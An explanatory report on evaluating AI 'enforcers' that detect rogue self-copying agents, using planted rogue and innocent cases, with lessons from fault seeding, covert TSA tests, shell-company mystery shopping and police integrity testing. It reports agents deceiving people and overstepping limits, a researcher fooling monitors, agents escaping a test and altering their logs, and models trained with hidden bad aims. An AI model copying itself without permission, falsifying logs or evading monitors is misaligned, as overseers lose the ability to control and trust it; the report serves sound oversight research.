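# Testing AI enforcers with planted rogue agents

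## What is an AI enforcer, and why is its record of catches not enough to judge it?

Companies increasingly run AI systems as agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision. Agents use software tools, write and run code, and sometimes start other agents to help. An agent can exceed its instructions. It might use computers without permission or start copies of itself that nobody asked for. A *rogue instance* is a running copy of an AI system that acts outside what its operators authorised. An *AI enforcer* is an AI system that looks for rogue instances and can act against them, for example by shutting them down, isolating them or reporting them to a person.

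A cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power from its data centres, might use an enforcer to check its machines for agents that copy themselves without permission. The enforcer reads records of which programs start, what they send over the network and which customer pays for them. Suppose it finds an agent that has launched a dozen copies of itself. This could be a rogue instance spreading, or a customer's own system that was set up to launch more copies whenever work piles up. The activity on the machines may look the same in both cases, because the difference is whether somebody permitted the copying, and that permission may be recorded in a contract or settings file that the enforcer never reads. The correct answer, rogue or innocent, is the *ground truth* of the case. The provider often doesn't have it in everyday operation, which causes most of the difficulty in judging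 an enforcer.

### What exists and what is only a proposal

Nobody appears to have published a trial of an enforcer like this one against live self-copying agents. The closest thing in use is the AI monitor, a model that reviews what other AI agents do, mostly inside the companies that build them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes one common arrangement. After an agent does its work, which may include safety research or training other models, a separate model reads the transcript and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers then judge the flagged transcripts and decide how to respond. This monitoring is "offline", meaning the review happens after the agent has acted, so it cannot prevent the first harmful step.

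Other monitors step in earlier. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the UK government, treats blocking as a core use of monitors. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that stop an agent's action before it does harm, and reports that a language model now commonly does the reviewing. In AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a monitor's alarm can trigger either an automated safeguard or a human review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. Activation probes, which read signals inside the model as it runs, come first, followed by a reviewer model, an investigator agent, a further stage of automated investigation, and finally people. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main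 oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

A monitor that can block actions already does part of an enforcer's job. But a monitor usually receives the transcript of an agent that the company knows it is running, while the cloud provider's enforcer has to find an agent that nobody told it about, perhaps without any transcript, and then decide what to do to it. Results from monitors are therefore only indirect evidence about enforcers, and that evidence is weakest on how well enforcers can find agents.

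Systems that would hunt rogue AIs across the open internet have been proposed but not built. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a rogue AI that was spreading worldwide and threatened catastrophe. Vermeer, who works at the American policy research organisation RAND, defines a rogue AI as one that operates outside human control and in ways its developers or users did not intend, but the paper covers only the most extreme cases. It considers three options: detonating nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground; shutting down the global internet; and sending AI tools after the rogue, for which Vermeer describes two designs.

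"Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines where the rogue runs and use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer compares them to malware that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, except that the vermin would spend the processing time on useless calculations. They would need to be able to hack into new systems and modify themselves as conditions changed. A kill switch would be desirable but perhaps optional, partly because the rogue might find it and use it. Digital vermin are not quite enforcers in the sense used here, because they don't distinguish rogue programs from legitimate ones, and any legitimate program on the same machine would presumably lose computing power too.

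"Hunter/killer AI" fits the definition much better. It would track the rogue from system to system and remove it. It would need the same hacking ability, the strength to beat an adaptable opponent, and some assurance that it would stay under human control or share human aims. Vermeer doubts that such an AI could be both strong enough and safe enough, since a tightly constrained hunter may lose to an unconstrained rogue. But the hunter could have whole data centres to run on while the rogue had to find computing power on stolen machines, and this advantage might make up for the constraints. Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but calls them "highly speculative". They would also complicate later testing, because a hunter/killer AI spreads across other people's computers and would look very much like a rogue to another enforcer that didn't know its mission.

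### Why the question is practical now

Vermeer's scenario is remote, but AI agents may already be able to go rogue on a smaller scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the companies' most capable internal models as they stood between mid-February and mid-March 2026, with access to the models' raw reasoning and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored their agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the plausible robustness to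 increase substantially within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more specific about the limits. The agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. That is reassuring as far as it goes, but an active investigation starts only once somebody suspects something, and raising the first suspicion is exactly the job an enforcer would have. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish the task or seem to. Outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. (Later in the year, agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) recounts.)

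The companies had a lot of influence over this exercise. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and they could redact what they had shared. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor relevant enough. These concessions would tend to make the published findings milder than the private ones, so they give little reason to doubt that small rogue deployments were plausible.

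METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Since current models do their hard thinking in readable text, METR judged that fooling the monitors would be very hard for them. Still, the monitors had gaps that nobody could have found by studying their catches.

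### What a tally of shutdowns leaves out

Suppose the cloud provider's enforcer shut down forty agents in March and sixty in April. There may have been more rogues in April, or the same number may have been present and the enforcer got better at finding them. It may also have become quicker to act, and the additional twenty were customers' legitimate systems. The provider couldn't tell which from the counts alone. A falling count could likewise mean that there are fewer rogues or that the rogues have learned to hide, and a month with no shutdowns could mean that the data centre has no rogues or that the enforcer detects nothing.

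Self-copying makes this worse, because ranking enforcers by their tallies can favor the slower one. An enforcer that stops a rogue at its first copy adds one or two shutdowns to its tally. A slower enforcer that lets the same rogue make thirty copies before shutting them all down adds about thirty.

The provider could find wrongful shutdowns by reviewing all sixty and asking the customers concerned, and those with legitimate systems would probably be quick to complain. Missed rogues are harder to find because a miss leaves no entry in the log. The provider would have to search through all the agents that the enforcer left alone, nearly all of them legitimate, using a method that is better than the enforcer or at least has different weaknesses.

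OpenAI has reported a check of this kind for its monitor, which flagged every transcript that human employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that outsiders learn little from this if the employees only notice obvious misbehaviour. The monitor and the employees could agree perfectly and still miss the same cases. Misses can also have different causes, and monika_j and Hobbhahn separate the claim that monitors cover every setting in which a developer runs agents from the claim that monitors would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. The cloud provider's enforcer might be excellent on the machines it patrols but never look at a tenth of the data centre, and its tally of catches would not show whether rogue agents were running there.

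### The four outcomes

Each time the enforcer comes to an agent, the agent is either rogue or innocent, and the enforcer either acts against it or leaves it alone. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | The enforcer acts | The enforcer leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is rogue** | Catch | Miss |
| **The agent is innocent** | Wrongful action | Correct restraint |

A tally of shutdowns combines the two outcomes in the column headed "acts" and leaves out the other column. Correct restraint is the easiest of the four outcomes to forget because nothing happens, but it is most of what a good enforcer does on an ordinary day.

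The table gives four measures. The *catch rate* is the share of rogue cases that the enforcer stops. The *wrongful action rate* is the share of innocent cases that it acts against. These two rates need to be read together, because an enforcer that shut down every agent in the data centre would have a perfect catch rate, and one that never acted would have a wrongful action rate of zero. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are rogue. *Precision* is the share of the enforcer's actions that are against real rogues, which matters to a customer whose system has just been shut down.

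Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If rogues are very rare, an enforcer may wrongly shut down only a tiny share of the innocent agents it examines, yet most of the agents it shuts down may still be innocent because it examines so many of them. The cloud provider doesn't know the base rate for the same reason it doesn't know how many rogues its enforcer missed.

### Planting cases with known answers

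Testers can get around this problem by supplying the ground truth themselves. A *planted case* is one that testers put in the enforcer's path, knowing whether it is rogue or innocent but not telling the enforcer. If they plant both rogues and innocents and record what the enforcer does with each, they can count all four outcomes, including misses.

The rogue cases vary in how real they are. A *red-team replicator* is an agent that testers build to copy itself inside a contained environment, as a rogue might. A *decoy* imitates the real thing but cannot do what it does, and a *honeypot* is a decoy that testers make attractive, so that whoever touches it reveals something about themselves. An enforcer shows little restraint by sparing a plain web server, so the useful innocent cases are *innocent lookalikes*, which resemble rogues but have authorisation, like the customer's system that copies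 itself when work piles up.

AI companies already test their monitors in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the sort of harmful action a misaligned model might take, and check whether the monitors flag them. Even in these tests, a "catch" can mean more than one thing. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts get past later filters and reach a human reviewer. Testers of an enforcer would have to decide beforehand whether a catch means noticing the rogue, telling someone or stopping it. They would also want to measure how long the catch took. GovAI asks companies to publish the lag between an attack and its detection, and that lag may matter as much as the catch if the rogue can copy itself.

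When both the bad and the innocent cases are labelled, a test can report both error rates. METR (2025) ran monitors over labelled agent runs, looking for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). When set to raise a false alarm on 5% of the innocent runs, the best monitors caught roughly 80% to 90% of the bad ones. METR concluded that such monitors can be useful where people have time to review some false alarms by hand. The cloud provider's enforcer might shut systems down without any human review, in which case each false alarm would take down a customer's system.

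These figures came from transcripts of known agents, not from a patrol, and a planted case is informative about real rogues only to the extent that it resembles them. It must also seem real to the enforcer. Models sometimes show *evaluation awareness*, meaning they recognize that they are being tested, whether or not they say so, and an enforcer that could identify the planted cases might treat them differently from real ones.

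## What do fault injection, penetration tests and mystery shoppers teach?

Software engineers, auditors and social scientists were planting cases long before there were AI agents to police. They had a version of the cloud provider's problem, since they could count the faults, weapons or shady customers that someone had caught, but not the ones that everyone had missed.

### Planted faults in software

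The number of faults that testers have found in a new program is a poor guide to how many are left. According to *Software Quality*, a component that yields many faults early in testing probably contains many more. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, then at IBM, devised a way to estimate the number remaining, called error seeding or fault seeding. Someone adds faults to the program on purpose and keeps a list of them, and the testers then look for faults as they normally would. In the version that Cameron teaches in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (2013), nobody tells the testers that faults were planted.

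Suppose someone plants 50 faults in a program and testers find 60. The list of planted faults shows that 40 of the 60 were planted, so the other 20 are natural faults, which the programmers made by accident. The testers found 80% of the planted faults. If they were equally good at finding natural faults, the 20 they found are 80% of the natural total, which must be about 25. About five natural faults are still in the program, along with ten planted ones that must be removed. In general, if testers find *s* of *S* planted faults and *n* natural ones, the estimated number of natural faults is *n* × *S* ÷ *s*.

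With only 50 planted faults, the estimate is rough. Testers with a true success rate between about 69% and 91% could easily have found 40 of the 50, and those rates would put the total number of natural faults between 22 and 29.

A bigger problem is that the method depends on planted and natural faults being equally easy to find. If natural faults were only half as easy to find, the testers would have found 40% of them, so the true total would be 50, and 30 would remain instead of 5. The testers' counts would be the same in either case. Statisticians later produced versions of the method that sort faults by difficulty, which helps somewhat. Suppose 40 of the planted faults were easy and 10 were hard, and the testers found 38 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones. If 16 of the 20 natural faults they found were easy and 4 were hard, the program had about 17 easy natural faults (16 ÷ 0.95)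 and about 20 hard ones (4 ÷ 0.2), or 37 in all. But this estimate relies on very few hard faults, and it can't account for any kind of fault that nobody thought to plant.

Mills's formula would work the same way for an AI enforcer. If testers planted 50 red-team replicators, and the enforcer stopped 40 of them plus 20 real rogues, the provider could estimate that about 25 real rogues had been present. The estimate would probably be too low, because a rogue instance, unlike a software fault, might try to hide.

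Mutation testing uses planted faults to grade a program's tests rather than to count the faults that remain. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "greater than" in place of "greater than or equal to". It runs the existing tests on every mutant, and the score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Unlike a fixed set of tests, an AI enforcer can behave differently when someone is grading it, so testers may need to keep the grading secret.

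Mutants are easy to make by the thousand, but the changes are small and mechanical, and it wasn't obvious that they resembled programmers' real mistakes. Andrews (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, checked this on several programs with large pools of tests and known faults. On the data then available, the mutants gave trustworthy results. Faults planted by hand gave less trustworthy results because they seemed to be harder to detect than real ones. Planted cases can therefore be too hard to detect as well as too easy, and Andrews could tell only because there were real faults to compare them with. Testers of AI enforcers have very few known rogue agents for such a comparison.

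Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program. No test can tell them apart from the original, so an engineer who counts them as misses underrates the tests. Testers would underrate an enforcer in the same way if they counted it as a miss when the enforcer didn't flag a planted "rogue" that, on a careful reading of its permissions, had done nothing unauthorised.

Chaos engineering plants faults in systems that customers are using. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are around to step in. The engineers know that the program is running but not which server it will pick next. They check whether customers can still watch films and how quickly the system recovers. An experiment that goes badly hurts customers, so practitioners start small, limit how many customers it can affect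 and keep a way to stop it at once. A live test with a replicator would need stricter limits because a replicator, unlike a server that has been shut down, can spread.

### Covert tests of guards

A penetration test is a break-in that the owner orders. The testers, often called a red team, may attack a computer network or try to walk into a building. Usually a few managers know about the test but the guards or administrators on duty do not, because the owner wants to see how the staff would respond to a real intruder.

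Before a test, the testers and the owner agree on rules of engagement, which typically cover which systems or buildings the testers may enter and when, which methods are off limits, whom to call if something goes wrong and who can halt the test. Testers who enter buildings also carry a letter of authorisation to show anyone who catches them, but it doesn't always prevent an arrest. In September 2019 sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two employees of the security firm Coalfire inside the county courthouse at night. Iowa's state court administration had hired the firm, and the two men had a letter to prove it, but county officials disputed the state's right to authorise a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. In this report's terms, the testers were innocent lookalikes whose permission came from an authority that the local enforcers didn't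 recognise. An AI enforcer could face the same problem in any large company where one department can authorise an agent without telling the department that runs the enforcer.

The best-known covert tests of guards took place at American airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) conducts or oversees passenger screening at 450 of them, according to DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), an unclassified summary from the office that audits the Department of Homeland Security. Roth (2015), who then led that office, told a Senate committee that his staff tried to carry simulated explosives and weapons through checkpoints and to enter secured areas by other routes.

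The results became public through a leak in June 2015, when ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. One tester set off the metal detector, and screeners did a pat-down but missed the fake explosive taped to the tester's back. A generous scorer might have given them partial credit for stopping the tester, even though the fake explosive got through.

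CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* reports that government officials confirmed the 67 failures to CNN. It puts the tests at dozens of airports, while The Washington Times (2015) puts them at eight. The Washington Times also reports that the inspector general blamed the technology, human error and the TSA's own procedures, and spoke of "layers of security simply missing". By then the agency had lost its acting director over the disclosure.

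Screeners caught three of the 70 attempts, or about 4%. Allowing for chance, the true rate for attempts like these could have been anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Seventy tests were therefore plenty to show that screening was failing, but far too few to rank the airports, since eight airports would have had about nine tests each. The testers' skill also affects how to interpret the result. Roth (2015) told a House committee that November that auditors with no special knowledge or training had carried out the tests. This makes the result worse for the TSA, because trained smugglers would presumably have done at least as well. If the testers had been experts with inside knowledge of the checkpoints, the same 67 failures would have been weaker evidence of what ordinary attackers could do.

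The published figure covers only misses. Screeners could have raised their score by searching every passenger by hand, and the reported results would not have shown the unnecessary searches.

It is also hard to know whether screening improved. Roth told the House committee that the TSA classifies the validated results as secret, along with any trends or comparisons, and he thought this justified. In *Frustrated Travelers*, his testimony of June 2016, Roth (2016) counted eight covert testing audits since 2004, but without the scores outsiders can't compare the results. Publishing the details would help attackers, as would publishing an enforcer's weak points. But secrecy this broad leaves the public relying on leaks to learn how well screening works.

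### Fictitious customers

Companies hire mystery shoppers to pose as customers and report on the service they get. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman used the same method to test whether firms that set up shell companies were obeying international standards. A shell company has no real business of its own but can hold bank accounts and property. Most are legal and harmless, but they are useful to money launderers when nobody can trace the owner, so the standards say the firms that set them up should collect proof of identity from every customer.

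Nobody knew how often the rules were broken. The researchers pointed out that the cases that reach the police or the newspapers are unrepresentative. Counts of prosecutions also give little idea of how many violations go unnoticed. In a post about *Global Shell Games* (2014) on the Global Anticorruption Blog, one of the three said they ran the experiment because they were frustrated by how poorly people measured whether such rules worked.

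The researchers used web searches to compile a list of 3,773 firms. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries to firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. (A later paper by all three and two others gives 7,146.) They wrote several versions of the email and assigned them to firms at random. The "placebo" came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant lived in a country such as Uzbekistan and worked on government procurement. In the terrorism version, the consultant was a citizen of a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions quoted the rules or offered extra money for confidentiality.

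*Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) describes how the researchers made their emails to firms seem real. Emails from consultants who were not native English speakers contained a couple of mistakes each, and the messages appeared to come from Europe or East Asia, although the researchers were in the United States. Each firm was approached twice, at least three months apart, so that it was less likely to notice the experiment. Two people coded every reply separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. The firms never knew they were in an experiment, but a university ethics board had approved it.

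Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. The more interesting result comes from comparing the versions. These are the figures for the international part of the experiment, which included only 63 American firms:

| What the firm did | Placebo (1,118 emails) | Corruption risk (429 emails) | Terrorism risk (425 emails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a company with no proof of identity | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
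| Asked for some proof, but below the standard | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Asked for certified proof | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Did not reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |

A customer who looked corrupt had almost the same chance of getting an anonymous company as one who looked harmless. The apparent terrorist had a somewhat lower chance, mostly because fewer firms answered. If the researchers had sent only suspicious emails, they would have known that 8.9% of firms failed the test but not that the warning signs had made almost no difference. Testers of an AI enforcer also need innocent cases, because an enforcer that shuts down half of the planted rogues is not telling them apart from innocent lookalikes if it shuts down half of those too.

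Findley and colleagues also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. The rate of such offers in the international sample was 8.4%, which gives a count of 12. Although the firms stopped almost 92% of attempts, a patient criminal needed only a dozen emails on average. Rogue instances that copy themselves might make a dozen attempts very quickly, so the chance of stopping every copy could be low even if the chance of stopping any one of them was high.

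Silence was the hardest result to interpret, because a firm might ignore an email that seemed risky or might never answer strangers. The researchers therefore wrote again to the silent firms with a bland question about whether they were still in business. The vast majority ignored that too, so most of the silence had not been caution. This matters for the United States, where 77% of enquiries in the separate American sample got no reply. American firms looked only a little worse than the rest across all emails (9.2% offered an anonymous company, against 8.4%), but much worse among firms that replied (41.5% against 16.5%). An enforcer's inaction can be just as hard to interpret, since the enforcer may never have looked at the agent.

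The disguise was not perfect. Some firms took the emails for a scam, a few threatened to call the police, and one American firm mocked the supposed terrorist for using a Google account. Real launderers may well approach firms through a lawyer or a mutual acquaintance, and an unsolicited email doesn't test how firms treat clients who arrive that way.

A decade later, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, reported a second round with about 5,400 enquiries. The share of emails that led to an offer that required no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The researchers were wary of reading much into these changes, because they had searched for firms more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed. Their scoring also ignored the biggest reform of the decade,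 the public registers of company owners, because those registers don't require documentary proof. They left open whether that was a flaw in the registers or in the test.

### Testing the police

Covert tests of police officers are the closest precedent for testing AI enforcers, since officers have power over other people and can misuse it. The Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing*, part of an inquiry into whether federal police should face such tests, treats mystery shopping as a mild form of the same practice. Typically, the internal affairs department stages a situation and watches how an officer responds. An undercover officer may hand in a wallet full of cash, offer a bribe at a traffic stop or leave valuables at a fake burglary. The officer being tested doesn't know it is a test and passes by following the rules. Some tests pick officers at random, and others target those already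 under suspicion.

U4's *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*, from an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, and DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), from a Geneva foundation that works on police reform, collect results from several countries:

| Programme | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, random, sample in a 1996 review | 355, involving 762 officers | No criminal failures, 7 procedural failures |
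| New York, targeted, same review | 45 | 12 criminal failures, 1 procedural failure |
| New York, 2002 | 486 | 54 officers failed |
| New South Wales, targeted, 1996–1999 | 90 | 37% failed, 27% passed, the rest went to further investigation or had no clear result |
| Romania, random and targeted, 2007–2010 | 118, involving 136 employees | 28% failed |
| Romania, random and targeted, 2011–2013 | 206, involving 239 employees | 16% failed |
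| Hungary, ten years | 8,830 | 137 led to criminal or administrative proceedings |

In the two New York programmes in the 1996 review, officers failed about 2% of the random tests and 29% of the targeted ones. Part of the gap arose because targeted tests go to people who are more likely to be corrupt, but the targeted tests were also better tests. When reviewers examined 40 of the random ones, they found 15 in which the officers did not appear to have noticed the bait. Some never got out of the patrol car. Scoring a test as a pass when the officer never saw the money inflates the pass rate, because the officer hasn't shown any honesty. Officers were also alone in only 18% of the random tests, compared with 67% of the targeted ones, and few people would pocket cash in front of a colleague. Before scoring an AI enforcer's response, testers would want to confirm from the logs that it came across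 the planted case.

The New South Wales failure rate depends heavily on which tests are counted. Failures were 37% of all tests but 58% of those with a clear pass or fail. Both figures are correct, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing the results can make the force look better or worse.

A falling failure rate is also ambiguous. The drop in Romania from 28% to 16% may mean that tests deterred corruption, or that officers had learned to recognise the tests. There is some evidence that people adapt. U4 reports that some traffic police in Hungary began to demand bribes from foreign drivers because foreigners were less likely to be undercover officials. In New York, the city's police watchdog, the Commission to Combat Police Corruption, found that the scenarios in random tests had become too routine and that officers might recognise them. Its *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission*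 (2001) also gives the police department's reply that even easily identifiable tests deter misconduct. That may well be true, but a test that officers recognise cannot show how they behave when they think nobody is watching.

Most integrity tests look for theft and bribery and have little to do with whether officers act against the wrong person. In one New York programme that came closer, testers deliberately provoked officers to see whether they would lose their temper and use force. Four officers failed in about 90 incidents, according to *Good Cops*, a City Journal article very friendly to the department. Tests can also make officers too cautious. U4 mentions New York officers who became paranoid about handling valuables at work. Similarly, an enforcer trained heavily on planted innocents might hesitate over real rogues, though this is a guess by analogy.

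The usual objection to integrity tests is that they are entrapment, where the tester induces someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. Defenders reply that there may be no other way to catch corruption, since both parties to a bribe are usually willing and neither complains. Witnesses told the Parliament of Australia inquiry that a fair test gives its subject a clear and equal chance to pass or fail. Leaving a wallet on a table meets that standard, but pressing money on a reluctant officer until they give in does not. Australian law has no defence of entrapment, but courts there can exclude evidence that officials obtained through it. Romania has banned testers from provoking an offence since 2011. Moldova's constitutional court struck down parts of the country's testing law in 2015, partly because they failed to protect the presumption of innocence, and parliament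 amended the law the next year.

Much of the fairness argument doesn't apply to an AI enforcer, because it won't go to prison for failing a test, but the argument about measurement still applies. If testers forge evidence so damning that any competent investigator would shut down an innocent agent, they learn nothing about the enforcer's judgement. An innocent lookalike should come with evidence of its authorisation that the enforcer could find if it looked, such as a valid entry in a settings file that it can open.

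### From police officers to copies of a model

Testing people is slow and expensive. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that a dedicated internal testing unit would cost about $8 million, and the 1996 New York review concluded that random tests were not worth the money. Findley and colleagues waited three months between approaches so that firms would not connect them. But testers can restart a copy of an AI enforcer with no memory of the previous test and run another within minutes, in a contained environment and without undercover staff.

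Testers can also show the same enforcer the same agent twice, changing only whether the agent had permission to copy itself. If the enforcer acts both times, it evidently isn't taking the permission into account. This kind of repeat test was impossible with the shell company firms, so the researchers had to send the placebo to some firms and the risky email to others, and rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable. Repeat tests work less well for an enforcer that keeps a long-term memory of its cases, because it might remember the first version.

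Variety among people is the main thing that doesn't carry over to AI enforcers. If a smuggler has to get past three guards who each catch 80% of smugglers, and the guards make unrelated mistakes, the smuggler gets past all three less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If three copies of one AI model replaced the guards, and the model always missed the same 20% of disguises and always caught the rest, each copy would still catch 80% of rogues, but the other 20% would get past all three. Real copies would probably fall between these two cases, because a model's answers vary from run to run and the copies may see different logs. But a rogue that discovered a weakness in one copy could probably use it on many others, in every data centre that ran the same model.

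Shared blind spots also limit what testers learn from running large numbers of tests. Suppose they write 20 scenarios and run each one 50 times. If the enforcer nearly always responds to a given scenario the same way, the repeats add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 50 runs each and a correlation of 0.9, the thousand tests provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. Testers would learn far more from a thousand different scenarios, but a person or another AI model has to invent them.

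## What can be planted, and how is it kept from doing harm?

A scenario for testing an AI enforcer can range from a simple text file to a working program that spreads across a network. More realistic scenarios better predict what the enforcer would do about a real rogue instance, but they are also more expensive and more dangerous. They also make the ground truth less certain, because a tester who releases a live agent has to find out what it did instead of deciding that in advance, as they would when writing a fake log.

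### Logs and inert decoys

Activity logs are the safest thing to plant because no agent is running that could escape. Testers take records of real agents' work, or have a model write fictional ones, and mix them in with ordinary records. The synthetic attacks that AI companies use on their monitors are an example. Testers can produce thousands of logs cheaply. But the rogue in a log can't hide when the enforcer investigates or make another copy after a shutdown, so logs test whether the enforcer notices a rogue, not whether it could stop one.

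A fictional log's ground truth is what its author intended, but the author can make mistakes, such as describing a "rogue" that never breaks a rule. A recorded log can also be false. In July 2026 AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI, and some of them found a way to make their logs show a different command from the one they had run. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found small alterations of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. A tester who labels a case from the agent's own transcript could therefore repeat the agent's deception, so testers need a second record that the agent can't access.

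Realistic logs can also trigger the safety filters on the enforcer's own model. The agents at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. An enforcer built on such a model might fail a test with a planted log for the same reason. That would count as a miss, but the fix would be to change the filter, not to improve the enforcer's judgement.

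An inert decoy sits on a real machine and does nothing. It could be a program named after a known agent tool, or a huge file of random numbers that resembles an AI model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make the model work). Testers can be sure it won't misbehave, but for the same reason it isn't clear that an enforcer should act against it. An enforcer that opens the file, finds random numbers and moves on has arguably done better than one that shuts the machine down.

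Antivirus testing has had the same problem. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from AMTSO, the industry's testing standards body, criticizes test collections that contain garbage files and "intendeds", programs that were meant to be malicious but cannot run. Antivirus companies had to detect these harmless files because testers would otherwise have marked their products down. Tests with badly labelled decoys could likewise reward enforcers for shutting down things that do no harm.

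### Decoys that catch rogues

Decoys that test an enforcer are easy to confuse with the decoys security teams use to catch intruders. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026), a recent example of the second kind, detects a common attack in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI agent obeys them. It gives agents fake tools that no honest task requires, including one named for sending data to an attacker's server. It also plants fake passwords and keys, and keeps lists of approved account numbers and addresses. An agent sets off an alarm if it uses a fake tool or password, or sends something to an address that isn't on the list.

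AgentShield caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, but all of those used GPT-4o-mini, and the data are consistent with an actual rate of up to 0.8%. On GPT-4o-mini, most alarms came from the approved lists rather than the decoys. The lists raised 120 alarms and the fake tools 15. The fake passwords raised none in the standard tests because the agents never browsed the files where they were stored. The count of 129 successful attacks is hard to reconcile with the 10% success rate the paper reports elsewhere for GPT-4o-mini, which would give about 51 successes in 512 runs.

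People who install AgentShield use the decoy to find out whether an agent has gone bad, while people who test an enforcer already know what the decoy is and want to see how the enforcer responds. Using the same fake password for both purposes might cause confusion. An enforcer that opened a folder of fake passwords while investigating a suspect would set off the alarm meant for rogues. Somebody would then have to decide whether it had overstepped or was doing its job, and testers would do well to settle that in writing beforehand.

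Traps can also supply ground truth. Rassul and Rashid used the alarms as labels to train a second detector, so nobody had to sort the runs by hand. Testers could collect examples of real rogues in the same way, but they would get only rogues that fall for traps, so an enforcer that did well on those might still miss more careful ones.

### Agents that do something

A scripted agent might start copies of itself, open network connections and leave files behind, as a rogue would, but it follows fixed steps and cannot choose to do anything else. Canale and Soulis (2026) used this approach in *Detecting Shadow AI* to test a detector for AI agents that employees run without their IT department's approval. They built 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, and gave some agents a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. Two simple rules based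 only on behaviour flagged every twin. The paper's detector, which also checked which service a program connected to, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its five runs.

To test an enforcer, the twins would need to differ in permission instead of in the service they use. The experiment also shows how much detection can depend on the script. In a separate trial, about one scan in three detected an agent that connected only now and then. Testers who script only rogues that connect often will therefore overestimate the enforcer's catch rate. A scripted rogue also can't adapt when the enforcer shuts down its first copy, unless the script's author planned for that.

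Researchers can make a plant less predictable by training a model to hold a hidden bad aim. Such a model might behave normally until it finds an unused server, then try to copy itself there. AI auditors have had some success at uncovering aims like these. Testers can't be sure the model learned what they trained it to do, and it may never misbehave during the test. They should therefore start timing detection only when it first breaks a rule, since before then there is no rogue instance to miss.

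Training can also teach a model more than the testers intended. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that contaminating 1–5% of a model's training data was enough to make it dishonest in unrelated areas. A model trained to have one bad habit may therefore have others that the testers don't know about. An "innocent" comparison model may also have hidden bad habits if a little of the bad data gets into its training.

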